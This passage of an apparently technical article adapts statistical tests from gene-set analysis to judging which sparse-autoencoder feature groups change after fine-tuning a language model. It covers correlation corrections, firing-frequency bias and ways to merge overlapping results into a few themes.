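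Repeating every fine-tune takes a lot of compute. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) instead reports one run per setting but runs five repeats of the setting that had varied most in earlier work. An analyst of features could do the same and use the repeated runs to roughly estimate σ_run for every group. The estimate may be wrong for other settings, but it is better than assuming σ_run is zero.

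### Three runs against three

Suppose the company with the flattery data trains three models on flattering conversations and three controls on ordinary ones. Using a frozen dictionary and a fixed set of prompts, the analyst averages the flattery features within each model to get six numbers. If the training data made no difference, any three of the six models would be equally likely to score highest. There are 20 ways to choose three from six, so the one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/20, or 0.05, even if all three flattery models score above all three controls. The two-sided minimum is 0.10. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) obtained this value on every measure and notes that it reflects complete separation and shouldn't be read as a null result.

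A p-value of 0.05 is enough for one group chosen in advance, but screening 300 groups with a Bonferroni correction requires about 0.00017. Four runs of each kind give 70 relabelings, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.014. Reaching 0.00017 takes eight runs of each kind, which give 12,870 relabelings.

Biologists have the same difficulty. Yaari, Bolen and colleagues (2013) report in *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* that permuting labels works poorly with fewer than about seven samples per group. They add that GSEA's guidance in that case is to shuffle genes instead, which brings back the assumption that genes are independent.

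Relabeling also assumes that the runs are alike in everything except the data. If all three controls ran on different hardware from the other runs, or on a later version of the training code, the test can't separate that difference from the effect of flattery. The runs in *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* used either two or four processors, but each arm had the same mix of two- and four-processor runs, so the hardware could not bias the comparison.

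### The variance inflation factor

The alternative to permutation is to keep the simple formulas and correct them for correlation. Love (2015), in *Gene set testing and correlations*, gives a short derivation. If m scores each have variance 1 and are independent, their sum has variance m. If every pair has correlation ρ, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρ, so the variance becomes m + m(m − 1)ρ. Dividing by m gives the variance inflation factor:

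VIF = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

When correlations differ between pairs, ρ is their average. The z-score shrinks by the square root of the factor.

In the running example of a model fine-tuned on bad advice, the advice group had 400 active features and a z-score of 2.3, and villain speech had 50 features and a z-score of about 8. With an average correlation of 0.02, the factor for advice is 1 + 399 × 0.02, or about 9, so its z-score falls to about 0.8. The factor for villain speech is about 2, and its z-score falls to 5.8. The same calculation for other correlations gives:

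| Average correlation | Advice: factor | Advice: z | Villain speech: factor | Villain speech: z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.3 | 1 | 8.1 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| 0.02 | 9.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 5.8 |
| 0.05 | 21 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Correlation lowers the z-scores of large groups most. The general group of 4,000 features had a z-score of almost 9, higher than that of villain speech. At a correlation of 0.02, its factor is 81 and its z-score falls to about 1. Dividing a group's size by its factor gives the equivalent number of independent features. At this correlation, that number is about 45 for the advice group and cannot exceed 50 for a group of any size.

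The z-scores for villain speech still overstate the evidence, because a count with an expected value of 2.5 doesn't follow a bell curve. As a rough check, the analyst can treat the 50 features as 25 independent ones, 7 or 8 of which increased, compared with an expected 1.25. The probability of that is between 0.00002 and 0.0002, or between 0.006 and 0.05 after multiplying by 300 to account for the number of groups. Villain speech remains the best lead, but the evidence is much weaker than the original probability of one in 90 million suggested.

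The correlation in this table is between the features' entries on the list (1 for increased, 0 for not), because the test counts entries. Change scores must be more strongly correlated to produce the same correlation between entries. If the scores follow a bell curve and the top 5% count as increased, a correlation of 0.08 between scores gives about 0.02 between entries. Correlation between scores therefore affects tests that average scores more than tests that count entries.

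This explains an apparent conflict between two simulation studies. Goeman and Bühlmann's counting test was still accurate at a correlation of 0.1. Wu and Smyth tested a set of 100 genes with a correlation of 0.05 and no real change, using four tests that compare average scores or ranks. At a nominal level of 5%, these tests gave false positives in 37–42% of simulations. The formula predicts 42%, because the factor is 5.95 and the true standard deviation of the average is therefore 2.4 times what the tests assume.

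### The CAMERA test

Wu and Smyth's own test, CAMERA, puts the factor into an ordinary comparison of two averages:

T = (z̄_in − z̄_out) / (s × √(VIF/m + 1/(N − m)))

Here, z̄_in and z̄_out are the average scores inside and outside the group, s is the spread of the scores, m is the size of the group and N is the number of features in the comparison. In the simulation where the other four tests gave misleading results, CAMERA rejected the null hypothesis 4.8% of the time at the nominal 5% level.

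Yaari and colleagues checked the correction on real measurements. They randomly split hepatitis C patients who had responded poorly to treatment into two groups, repeated this 10,000 times, and tested a set of immune genes each time. When they ignored the correlation, 68.5% of the splits gave a significant result. CAMERA's factor lowered this to 2%, which is too cautious for a 5% test, and a version that allows each gene its own variance gave 5.2%. That version is better for raw differences in activation, because common and rare features have very different variances. CAMERA's factor should be adequate for t-statistics, which already have similar variances.

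### Why features vary together

Features vary together partly because concepts occur together in text. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) attributes high co-occurrence between features to mixtures of concepts and to strongly correlated concepts. If a sample of prompts happens to include many contract disputes, this will affect all the features for legal language at once.

Feature splitting adds near-copies of a feature, but the resulting correlations can be positive or negative. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes two ways several features can represent one continuous concept. They can be active together, which makes their correlations positive, or each can cover its own part of the range, so that they are rarely active on the same token and their correlations are negative. Correlations also depend on whether activity is measured per token or per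 prompt. Features for two different drugs may never be active on the same token but still both be more active in prompts about medication.

The paper fits a statistical model that separates direct links between features from correlations that arise through other features. CAMERA doesn't need this distinction, because an indirect correlation inflates the variance just as much as a direct one. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) defines a co-activation rate, which is how often feature j is active when feature f is. Such rates are useful for spotting near-copies but can't replace the correlation of the change scores.

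To estimate the factor from prompts, an analyst can adapt Wu and Smyth's procedure:

1. For each feature, take its difference between the models on every prompt and subtract the feature's average difference. This removes the effect of fine-tuning and leaves the noise.
2. Divide by the feature's standard deviation.
3. For each prompt, add up the results over all features in the group.
4. Square these sums, average them over the prompts and divide by m.

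This gives the VIF for scores without computing the 79,800 pairwise correlations in a group of 400 features. The activations must also be reproducible. In a BatchTopK dictionary, whether a feature is active on a token can depend on the other text in the batch, so *MetaSAEs* (2026) fixes a threshold for each feature on 5 million tokens before measuring how often features occur together.

With 500 prompts, an estimated factor of 9 has a standard error of about 0.6. With six training runs, the standard error is about 6, which makes the estimate almost worthless. Correlations between prompts can't simply make up for having so few runs, because training runs have their own pattern of noise. If a run shifts the activation vector in some direction, all features that read from that direction shift together, whether or not they occur in the same prompts. Yaari and colleagues suggest borrowing gene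 correlations from other experiments. For models, the correlations could come from earlier fine-tunes of the same base model, measured with the same frozen dictionary.

### Rotation tests for a few runs

Rotation tests avoid the limit of 20 relabelings by assuming that the noise is normally distributed. *ROAST* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2010) introduced them for gene sets. With three flattery runs and three controls, each feature has six values. Subtracting their mean leaves a vector in a five-dimensional space, where one direction represents the difference between flattery and control. If the flattery data had no effect, the vector would be equally likely to point in any direction.

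The test rotates the arrow at random, for example 10,000 times, and applies each rotation to every feature in the group, which preserves their correlations. The p-value is the share of rotations in which the group's score is at least as high as the real one. There are infinitely many possible rotations, so p-values can fall far below 0.05. The method is self-contained and, as Love notes, works with any linear model, so it can also adjust for known differences such as hardware. A fast version, fry, gives p-values that don't depend on the number of rotations, according to RDocumentation, a collection of software manuals.

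The rotation test gets its extra precision by assuming a bell curve, and six runs are too few to check that assumption. Two of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's three scores were almost equal and the third was about eight points lower, which they interpret as an occasional failure rather than ordinary scatter. A rotation test would underestimate how often such a failure produces a large difference.

### What the correction costs

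Correcting for correlation reduces a test's power only slightly when the genes are independent. In one of Wu and Smyth's simulations of this case, CAMERA detected a small change 70% of the time, compared with 72% for an uncorrected test. When the genes had a correlation of 0.05, CAMERA detected a change twice as large only 53% of the time. Most of this loss of power is unavoidable, because correlated genes carry less information.

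Real data show the same trade-off. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which an uncorrected test had found both a true and a false gene set. CAMERA removed the false set in all seven but missed the true one in two. As a compromise, RDocumentation's *limma (version 3.28.14)* page offers a preset correlation of 0.01 for every set, which gives up strict error control but ranks closely coordinated sets higher. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain* reports results for preset values of 0.01 and 0.05 as well as for estimated correlations. Making the same comparison in the running example would not change the ranking, because at every correlation in the table, advice is far from significant and villain speech is well past the significance threshold.

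Changing the unit can recover some of the lost power. Taguchi and Turki (2026), in *Reduced Detection of Human Orphan Gene Transcripts in Disease Tissue*, studied genes that have no recognizable counterpart in other species. They compared changes in the RNA copies (transcripts) of these genes with changes in similar transcripts of ordinary genes, using diseased and healthy tissue from the same people. They ran the comparison twice, first with CAMERA and then with one average per patient:

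| Disease | Transcripts | Equivalent independent transcripts | P-value, CAMERA | Patients | P-value, patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psoriasis | 1,538 | 5.4 | 0.11 | 24 | 0.0008 |
| Throat cancer | 611 | 45.7 | 0.15 | 57 | 0.016 |
| Liver cancer | 649 | 13.6 | 0.21 | 70 | 0.000000001 |

Taguchi and Turki attribute the gap to the different units. Another likely reason is that their second analysis subtracts the ordinary transcripts within each patient, which cancels any noise that affects both kinds of transcript.

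The same design works for features. For each prompt, the analyst subtracts the average change outside the group from the average change inside it, then runs a t-test on these differences across prompts. This is a competitive test with prompts as the unit of observation. It needs no inflation factor, because the correlation between features already affects how much the differences vary across prompts. With several training runs, the analyst can instead compute one difference per run.

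### Knockoffs for individual features

Model-X knockoffs account for correlation between features when selecting individual ones. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied them to Pythia-70M, a small open language model, to find features associated with the sentiment of movie reviews. The method builds a synthetic copy of each feature, called a knockoff, that has the same correlations with the other features but carries no extra information about sentiment. A regression then predicts sentiment from the originals and the knockoffs together. Each feature's score W is the size of its coefficient minus the size of its knockoff's.

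An unrelated feature's score against its knockoff, W, is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. Enkhbayar took the 512 most active of 32,768 features, measured them on 4,096 sentences and aimed for a false discovery rate of 10%. The procedure selected 129 features with W of at least 0.158. That threshold was allowed only if at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower.

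The guarantee depends on knockoffs that match the true distribution of the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but SAE features are zero most of the time, and these knockoffs are almost never exactly zero. The regression may therefore select one over the other for reasons unrelated to sentiment. Also, if two features are almost identical, this way of building knockoffs makes every knockoff almost identical to its original, and the method loses power for all 512 features.

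A feature can miss the threshold because the data are limited or because a similar feature already supplies the same information, so Enkhbayar's conclusion that the unselected 75% are noise or spurious correlations doesn't follow. The experiment also used only one layer of one small model and a single random draw of knockoffs, and it left out 98% of the dictionary, including most rare features.

An analyst could compare two models by replacing the sentiment label with "base" or "fine-tuned" and giving each prompt to only one model, which keeps the observations independent. Each observation would still be a prompt, so the selected features would describe only the one fine-tuned model. Guo and colleagues note that this kind of error control does not test whether changing a selected feature would change the model's answer.

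## Features that change whatever the training data

Correcting for correlation deals with chance, but a group of features can also stand out in every new sample of prompts for a reason unrelated to the training data. The features may be easier to measure than others, or almost any fine-tuning may change them. Biologists ran into the measurement problem in RNA sequencing, where long genes appeared to change more often than short ones.

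### Why long genes look enriched

RNA sequencing breaks RNA into fragments and counts how many of them, called reads, match each gene. A long gene yields more reads than a short one with the same number of RNA copies. More reads make the measurement more precise, so the same relative change is easier to detect in the long gene.

Suppose a gene of 1,000 bases gets 100 reads in healthy tissue and a gene of 4,000 bases gets 400, and a disease raises the expression of both by 20%. The counts rise to 120 and 480. The random error in a count is roughly its square root, so the difference is 20 ± 15 for the short gene (a z-score of about 1.3) and 80 ± 30 for the long one (about 2.7). Only the long gene's change is significant at the 0.05 level. Dividing the counts by gene length makes the expression levels comparable, but it doesn't make the short gene's measurement more precise.

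This affects gene sets because genes with related functions often have similar lengths. *Gene ontology analysis for RNA-seq* (Young, Wakefield and colleagues, 2010) examined 7,873 Gene Ontology categories and found many with unusually long or short genes. The hypergeometric test treats every gene as equally likely to land on the list of changed genes, so a category of long genes can look enriched even if the treatment had no particular effect on it.

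### The GOseq correction

Young's team developed a method called GOseq, which estimates the effect of length from the data and builds it into the test:

1. Test every gene for change, and mark it 1 if it changed and 0 if it didn't.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these marks that gives the probability of a 1 at each gene length. The curve can't fall as length increases, because longer genes give the test more power.
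3. Draw a random list of genes as long as the real one, giving each gene a chance of selection that depends on its height on the curve. Count the category's genes on the list. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random lists with at least as many as the real one.

A faster version replaces the random draws with the Wallenius distribution, a variant of the hypergeometric distribution that makes genes in the category more or less likely to be drawn than other genes by a fixed ratio. That ratio is the curve's average height for genes in the category divided by its average height for all other genes. The results were close to those from 200,000 random draws, but Young and colleagues recommend random draws when the curve covers a wide range of probabilities.

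In prostate cancer cells treated with a male hormone, 8 of GOseq's top 25 categories differed from the standard test's. "Membrane" fell from rank 16 in the standard test to 702 in GOseq, while a category for one step of protein production, whose genes average only 708 bases, rose from 92 to 8. Another team had measured liver and kidney samples with both sequencing and microarrays. Microarrays don't show the length bias, so they served as a check. GOseq's categories agreed better with the microarray results than the standard test's did, although the improvement was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.067).

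The number of reads also depends on how strongly the cell expresses the gene. When the team corrected for total reads instead of length, more than half of the significant categories changed, and only one of the original top ten remained. They think the length correction is always necessary because length is a technical factor. They leave the correction for expression level to the user because whether to use it depends on the question being asked, and the same choice arises for features.

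Some newer software reduces gene-length bias when it counts reads, according to *Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements*. In 2026, Bora and colleagues still listed gene length among the lesser-known problems of enrichment analysis.

### When the effect of length varies between samples

GOseq corrects for differences in power. A second kind of length bias distorts the measured changes themselves, so it also affects tests that use the whole ranked list. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* found it in 30 of 35 human and mouse datasets. In these 30, the correlation between gene length and measured change had a median size of 0.18 and reached 0.43.

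To test whether the correlation was biological, the researchers compared replicates, which are samples from the same experimental condition, so any differences between them are unrelated to the treatment. The correlation also appeared between replicates in nearly all 35 datasets, with a median of 0.22 for the worst pair in each dataset. In these comparisons, gene-shuffling GSEA regularly reported hundreds of enriched sets. Many of these sets contained unusually short genes, such as those for ribosomes (the cell's protein factories), or unusually long ones, such as those for the material between cells.

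Dividing by length couldn't fix this, because the effect of length differed from sample to sample. The researchers instead estimated the trend separately for each sample and subtracted it. This weakened the correlation in all 30 datasets and brought it below 0.05 in 26.

The correction for gene length could also have removed real effects, so the researchers tested it on cells changing from one type to another, a process that strongly activates long genes. After the correction, the gene set for the material between cells was still enriched, and a false result for ribosomes disappeared. A correction for length can apparently preserve a real signal in long genes, probably because the affected genes changed more than other genes of the same length.

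### Firing frequency as the counterpart of length

Some features are active on thousands of times as many tokens as others. A feature that is active on many prompts gives a test more data, so a small shift is more likely to pass the cut-off. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this bias in comparisons of language models. In genomics, *Genes and Diseases* reports that the genes most predictably found to change are generally highly expressed, and high expression is the closest parallel to a feature being active often.

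The running example of a model fine-tuned on bad advice shows how much the bias could matter. Of the 12,000 active features, 600 increased, and the "advice" group looked mildly enriched, with 30 increased features against an expected 20. Suppose 4,000 of the active features are frequent and 8,000 are rare, and the frequent ones increased eight times as often:

| | Frequent | Rare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
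| Active features | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| Share that increased | 12% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Advice features | 230 | 170 | 400 |
| Increased advice features expected | 27.6 | 2.6 | 30.2 |
| Villain speech features | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Increased villain speech features expected | 2.4 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

More than half of the advice features are frequent, compared with a third of all active features. Adjusting for this raises the expected number of increased advice features to about 30, which matches the observed number, so their enrichment falls from 1.5 to about 1. Villain speech has 15 increased features where 2.9 would be expected after the same adjustment, so its enrichment falls only from 6 to 5.3.

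The correction can also reveal a theme. If a group has 100 features, all rare, and 6 increased, the uncorrected enrichment is 1.2. Only 1.5 would be expected to increase at the rate for rare features, so the corrected enrichment is 4.

A different change score can reverse the bias. Young and colleagues found that a cut-off based on the ratio between two expression levels can select short genes more often than long ones, because ratios between small counts are noisy. Similarly, a feature that goes from one active token to three has tripled its firing frequency, perhaps by chance. The analyst should therefore plot the share of changed features against firing frequency before choosing a correction.

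Training runs could also produce a bias like the sample-specific one. If one run happens to make all activations slightly larger, frequent features may rise together, and in another run they may fall. Two control runs that differ only in their random seed can serve as replicates. If the differences between them show a trend with feature frequency, that trend can't come from the training data.

### Genes and features that turn up everywhere

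Some genes belong to so many gene sets that they make unrelated sets look enriched. Gillis and Pavlidis (2011), in *The Impact of Multifunctional Genes on "Guilt by Association" Analysis*, measure this by giving each gene the score

Σ 1/(n_in × n_out), summed over all sets that contain the gene

Here n_in is the number of genes in the set and n_out is the number outside it. The weights give small sets more influence. Among 10,000 genes, membership in a set of 5 adds about 95 times as much as membership in a set of 500.

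They then used this one ranking to predict the members of every Gene Ontology set. The average AUC was 0.90, where AUC is the probability that a random member of a set ranks above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5. Gillis and Pavlidis point out that this is circular, because the ranking comes from the same sets. But the ranking also predicted 4,069 sets of disease genes from another database, with an average AUC of 0.76. It did slightly better than an algorithm that uses protein interaction data on each of the four other disease gene lists where they could compare the two. The ranking may succeed partly because researchers study disease genes more and so record more functions for them.

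The link to enrichment results is less direct. Gillis and Pavlidis mention only a preliminary analysis in which multifunctional genes were more likely to appear as changed. Ballouz, Pavlidis and Gillis later reported in *Using predictive specificity to determine when gene set analysis is biologically meaningful* (2016) that such genes are likely to appear in study results and produce unspecific enrichments that a small change in the data can overturn.

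In *Predictability of human differential gene expression*, Crow, Lim and colleagues (2019) used more than 600 studies to estimate how likely each gene is to change in any given study. These estimates predicted which genes changed in individual studies with an average AUC of about 0.8, without information about what each study compared. Genes related to sex, immunity and stress were prominent among those that often changed, while *Differential Expression Enrichment Tool (DEET)* notes that genes for basic cell maintenance rarely did.

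Crow and colleagues attribute the pattern to biology that many conditions share, not to measurement artifacts. Predictions based on gene function did poorly in their tests, which suggests that having many functions isn't the main reason the same genes keep turning up.

The closest equivalents in a dictionary are dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that in one late layer, about 20% of the features active on more than 10% of tokens raised or lowered the probability of next tokens that start with a particular letter. If fine-tuning taught a model to begin its answers with "Certainly", a feature for the letter "c" might become more active, and a "spelling" group could appear to change even though nothing about the model's spelling had changed.

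A multifunctional gene belongs to many sets because researchers have recorded many functions for it, but a dense feature has one label, so a taxonomy that allows one category per feature puts it in only one group. A dense feature can enter many groups if the analyst links features that are often active together, unless the measure corrects for how often each feature is active, as pointwise mutual information does.

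Deleting dense features would be too drastic, since some carry real information. Gillis and Pavlidis similarly argue that forcing every gene in a network to have the same number of connections would hide the bias but destroy real differences. A milder check is to rerun the test without the densest features and see which groups depend on them.

### What almost any fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning can change the length and layout of answers as well as their content, and these changes can dominate a comparison based on the models' own answers. Suppose the base model writes 300 tokens per answer and the fine-tuned model writes 100, and a feature for polite openings is active on the first 10 tokens in both. The feature's firing frequency rises from 3.3% to 10%, although both models open their answers in the same way. Features for closing remarks would also fire more often, and features for the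 middle of long explanations would fire less often.

Running both models on identical text removes this effect, because every feature is then measured on the same tokens in both models. The text can include answers from both models, as in Kassem's Delta-Crosscoder experiments, so that it still contains behavior learned in fine-tuning. Changes in how the model represents formatting remain. For example, a model that has learned to write in bullet points may activate list features more strongly even on ordinary prose.

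Chopra's study fine-tuned one model on four separate tasks, which is the right design for finding features that change whatever the training data. The share of changed features in each category means little without knowing how common that category is among all features, so it would be more informative to count the tasks in which each feature changed. If 10% of features change in each task independently, about 1 in 10,000 should change in all four. A much larger fraction would be evidence of a generic effect, although some of the overlap could occur because certain features fire often.

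### Traces of narrow training on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning does nearly the opposite, leaving a change that is specific to the training data but appears on almost any text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models, each trained on a single theme such as a false fact, risky financial advice or a secret word. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random passages of web text and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

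When the researchers added this average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations, the model wrote text resembling its training data. For example, the model trained on risky financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist. The researchers also gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which identified the broad theme for 91% of the models using up to five test prompts. An agent that could use up to 50 prompts but had no information about the activations identified it for 39%.

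The likely cause is overfitting. Every training example shares the same theme, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that theme all the time. To test this, the team replaced the fine-tuned model's activation along the average difference with the base model's value. This worsened predictions of the training data in all three models and improved predictions of ordinary text in two.

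Such a trace shifts the activations by a similar amount on every prompt, so a feature with a matching direction may rise almost everywhere. Because the change varies little between prompts, the feature's paired t-statistic can become very large. An analyst could therefore find a significant finance theme using only prompts about cooking. That would be good evidence that the training data was about finance, but it wouldn't mean that the model brings up finance when asked for a recipe.

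The trace also makes artificial test models easier to interpret than ordinary ones. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten training documents substantially reduced the trace. When the mix was half unrelated passages and half training documents, the agents no longer reliably identified the theme, although some models also learned the false facts less well. The team found little or no trace in three models that had gone through general chat training. A method that works on narrowly trained models, such as the ten used to test Delta-Crosscoder, may therefore do worse on a commercial model trained on varied data.

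### How the choice of prompts favors some groups

The choice of prompts affects the result even when the background list is correct. The advice features in the example are frequent, probably because most of the prompts ask for advice. With prompts about programming, many of these features would be rare or inactive, and code features would be favored instead.

General text avoids favoring one suspected theme. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) looks for side effects of fine-tuning by running broad text collections, instead of task-specific data, through a crosscoder. It found that such text covers a wide range of concepts, including harmful ones, but may contain too few examples of rare abilities. When the researchers also ran the fine-tuning data through the crosscoder, only 40% of the most activated features closely matched those found with general text, so the two kinds of text reveal partly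 different features.

*Reviving Your MNEME* suggests oversampling rare topics, or including more text about them than a random sample would. This gives their features enough tokens for a reliable measurement, but it also makes those features fire more often. A correction for firing frequency must therefore use the frequency measured on the comparison's own prompts, not a published figure for ordinary web text. Testing general text and topic prompts separately is also useful, because a theme that appears only with the topic prompts may be limited to that context.

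### Three corrections and what they remove

The simplest correction compares each group with other features that fire about as often. The analyst sorts the active features into perhaps 20 bands by firing frequency, then draws 10,000 random sets, each with as many features from each band as the group has. The p-value is the share of these sets with at least as many changed features as the group.

The frequencies should come from the base model. Fine-tuning may have made some features frequent, and sorting by their new frequency would hide the change the analyst is looking for.

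Matching removes real signal when one group makes up much of a band. Suppose 100 features are active on over 10% of tokens, and 40 of them concern tone. Of the tone features, 30 increased, compared with 6 of the other 60. If the random sets can include tone features, the rate of increase is 36%, so 14.4 tone features are expected to increase and the enrichment is 2.1. If the random sets use only the other 60 features, the rate is 10%, so 4 are expected to increase and the enrichment is 7.5. The comparison features should therefore come from outside the group, even if this leaves few of them in some bands.

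The second correction fits a curve, as GOseq does, with firing frequency in place of gene length. It needs no bands and uses the data better when few features have a given frequency. In the running example, the average probability of change is 7.5% for advice features and 4.9% for the rest, so the Wallenius distribution would make advice features about 1.5 times as likely to be on the list. Random draws are safer here than the Wallenius distribution because the probabilities differ eightfold between frequent and rare features.

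Mi, Di and colleagues (2012), in *Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression*, instead adjust for gene length by including it as a variable in a logistic regression, a model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. An analyst of features could include firing frequency in a similar way, for example with the equation

log(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × group + b₂ × log(frequency)

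where p is the probability that the feature changed and "group" is 1 for members and 0 for others. A positive b₁ means that members changed more often than other features with the same frequency. The analyst can add further terms, for example for the layer. For a ranked-list test, the equivalent is to subtract the average change score of features with a similar frequency from each feature's score.

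A fitted curve removes any real tendency of frequent features to change more. Young and colleagues doubted that a biological process could cause a trend with gene length as large as the technical one. That argument is weaker for features, because training a model to be polite in every answer should mainly affect features that are active in most answers. The curve would treat part of that effect as bias. One way to avoid this is to fit the curve to the changes between the base model and a control fine-tune, which contain the measurement bias but not the behavior of interest.

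The third correction, subtracting the changes in a control fine-tune, removes generic effects that firing frequency doesn't predict, such as a new answer format. If the control is trained on good advice in the same fields, rather than on unrelated text, subtraction should also remove much of the trace that narrow training leaves of its topic. Subtraction doesn't make rare features easier to measure, so the differences still need a frequency correction. It also adds the control's own random variation, so with one run of each kind, the variance due to training runs is twice that of a single run.

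Subtraction removes real signal when both kinds of training cause the same behavior, such as a loss of refusals. A company that has fine-tuned the same base model many times could label generic changes instead of deleting them. It could use one frozen dictionary to count how often each feature changed in earlier runs, much as Crow and colleagues did for genes, and report these counts next to each group's enrichment. Immune genes change in many diseases, but inflammation can still be the main problem in one of them. A drop in refusals may likewise be common after fine-tuning and still be the most important thing to report about a particular model.

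## Turning overlapping results into a few named themes

Even after every correction is applied to a test of 300 groups, one real change usually makes several groups significant, because groups share members. The analyst therefore has to work out how many separate changes there are before naming any of them.

### Why one change produces several results

Terms in the Gene Ontology overlap because they form a hierarchy, so a gene listed under cartilage development is automatically listed under skeletal development too. As Ramlow, Scholtes and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ontologizer 3*, testing each term separately therefore tends to return a long list of related terms, and the user has to choose among them.

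Feature groups can overlap too. A taxonomy with broad and narrow categories has the same nesting. An analyst who groups a dictionary's features once by label and once by direction will also test many of them twice. Only a single flat taxonomy with one category per feature avoids overlap, but then a feature for villains' threats has to go under either villains or threats.

Suppose the taxonomy for the model fine-tuned on bad advice allows several categories per feature. As before, 600 of the 12,000 active features increased.

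| Group | Active features | Increased | Expected | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villain speech | 50 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Threats | 40 | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Fictional dialogue | 120 | 19 | 6 | 3.2 |

Of the 12 increased features in the threats group, 11 are also in the villain speech group. The fictional dialogue group contains every feature in villain speech and 70 others. Together, the three groups contain only 20 different increased features, 15 of which are in villain speech. A reader could easily count three separate findings, because each group passes a hypergeometric test with a Bonferroni correction for 300 groups.

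### Testing narrow categories first

Alexa, Rahnenführer and Lengauer (2006), in *Improved scoring of functional groups from gene expression data*, used the hierarchy itself to remove duplicates. The simpler of their two algorithms, elim, works from the bottom up:

1. Test the narrowest categories.
2. If a category is significant, remove its genes from every broader category above it.
3. Test the next level with the genes that remain, and continue to the top.

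In the example, villain speech comes first and is significant, so its 50 features are removed from the fictional dialogue group. Of the remaining 70 features, 4 increased, compared with an expected 3.4. The p-value for fictional dialogue rises from about 0.000007 to 0.45, so villain speech accounted for the whole result.

A broader category sometimes keeps part of its significance after its subcategory's genes are removed. The software manual *Gene set enrichment analysis with topGO*, by Alexa and Rahnenführer (2008), compares leukemias that start in two kinds of immune cell, B cells and T cells. The category "regulation of T cell activation" has 19 genes, 12 of which changed. Its subcategory "positive regulation of T cell activation" has 15 genes, 9 of which changed. Without those 15, the broader category has four genes, three of which changed, and its p-value rises from about one in 8 million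 to 0.005.

The result depends on the cut-off in step 2, which is 0.01 in the manual. The procedure removes all of a subcategory's genes from the categories above it if the subcategory's p-value is 0.009, but none if it is 0.011. The later p-values also depend on the earlier tests, so the usual corrections for multiple testing no longer strictly apply. *Functional Abstraction as a Method to Discover Knowledge in Gene Ontologies* notes that the procedure can select terms that were not significant in the original test. For features, elim is a reasonable way to shorten a list that has already passed an ordinary test.

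### Finding the fewest groups that explain the list

Elim can't choose between villain speech and threats, because neither group contains the other. Model-based gene set analysis (MGSA), which Bauer and colleagues published in 2010, can compare them because it evaluates all groups together. It assumes that a few groups are truly active and that an active group activates all its members. The measurements are noisy, so an inactive gene appears changed with probability α, and an active gene appears unchanged with probability β. For any choice of active groups, the probability of the observed list is

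α^n₁₀ × (1 − α)^n₀₀ × β^n₀₁ × (1 − β)^n₁₁

Each n is a number of genes. Its first subscript is 1 for genes that appear changed and 0 for the rest, and its second is 1 for genes in an active group and 0 for the rest. Each group has a small prior probability p of being active, which penalizes explanations that need many groups.

For the feature example, let α = 0.05, β = 0.7 and p = 0.01. Compared with having no active groups, each increased feature that an active group covers multiplies the probability by 0.3/0.05 = 6, and each covered feature that did not increase multiplies it by 0.7/0.95, or about 0.74. Each active group also divides the probability by 99, because the prior odds are 0.01 to 0.99.

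| Active groups | Increased features covered | Other features covered | Probability of the list, relative to no active groups | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Villain speech | 15 | 35 | 10.7 million | 108,000 |
| Threats | 12 | 28 | 421,000 | 4,250 |
| Fictional dialogue | 19 | 101 | 25 | 0.25 |
| Villain speech and threats | 16 | 46 | 2.2 million | 228 |

The remaining combinations have negligible values. Dividing each value by the total gives villain speech a 96% probability of being active and threats 4%. Fictional dialogue covers the most increased features but does worst, because it also covers 101 that did not increase. With 300 groups there are too many combinations to list, so Ontologizer 3 samples them at random, favoring the more probable ones, and estimates α, β and p as it samples.

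Ramlow and colleagues tested MGSA on simulated gene lists. They picked random GO terms, put a fraction of each term's genes on the list and added unrelated genes as noise. Both MGSA and separate tests of each term with a Bonferroni correction reliably found the chosen terms, but a much larger share of the terms MGSA reported were correct. The simulation closely matches the model's assumptions, so the advantage may be smaller on real data.

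MGSA has a serious weakness when applied to features, which is that it treats members as independent once the active groups are fixed. Fifteen near-copies of one feature would contribute the same factor of 6¹⁵ as fifteen unrelated features. The 96% is therefore a reason to prefer villain speech to threats once a test that accounts for correlation has shown that something in this area changed. It is not the probability that fine-tuning changed villain speech.

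### Mapping results by shared members

A third approach keeps every significant group but displays related ones together. An enrichment map shows each group as a point and links groups that share many members. Bora and colleagues recommend such a map, or a clustered heat map, because the same few genes may produce several of the results.

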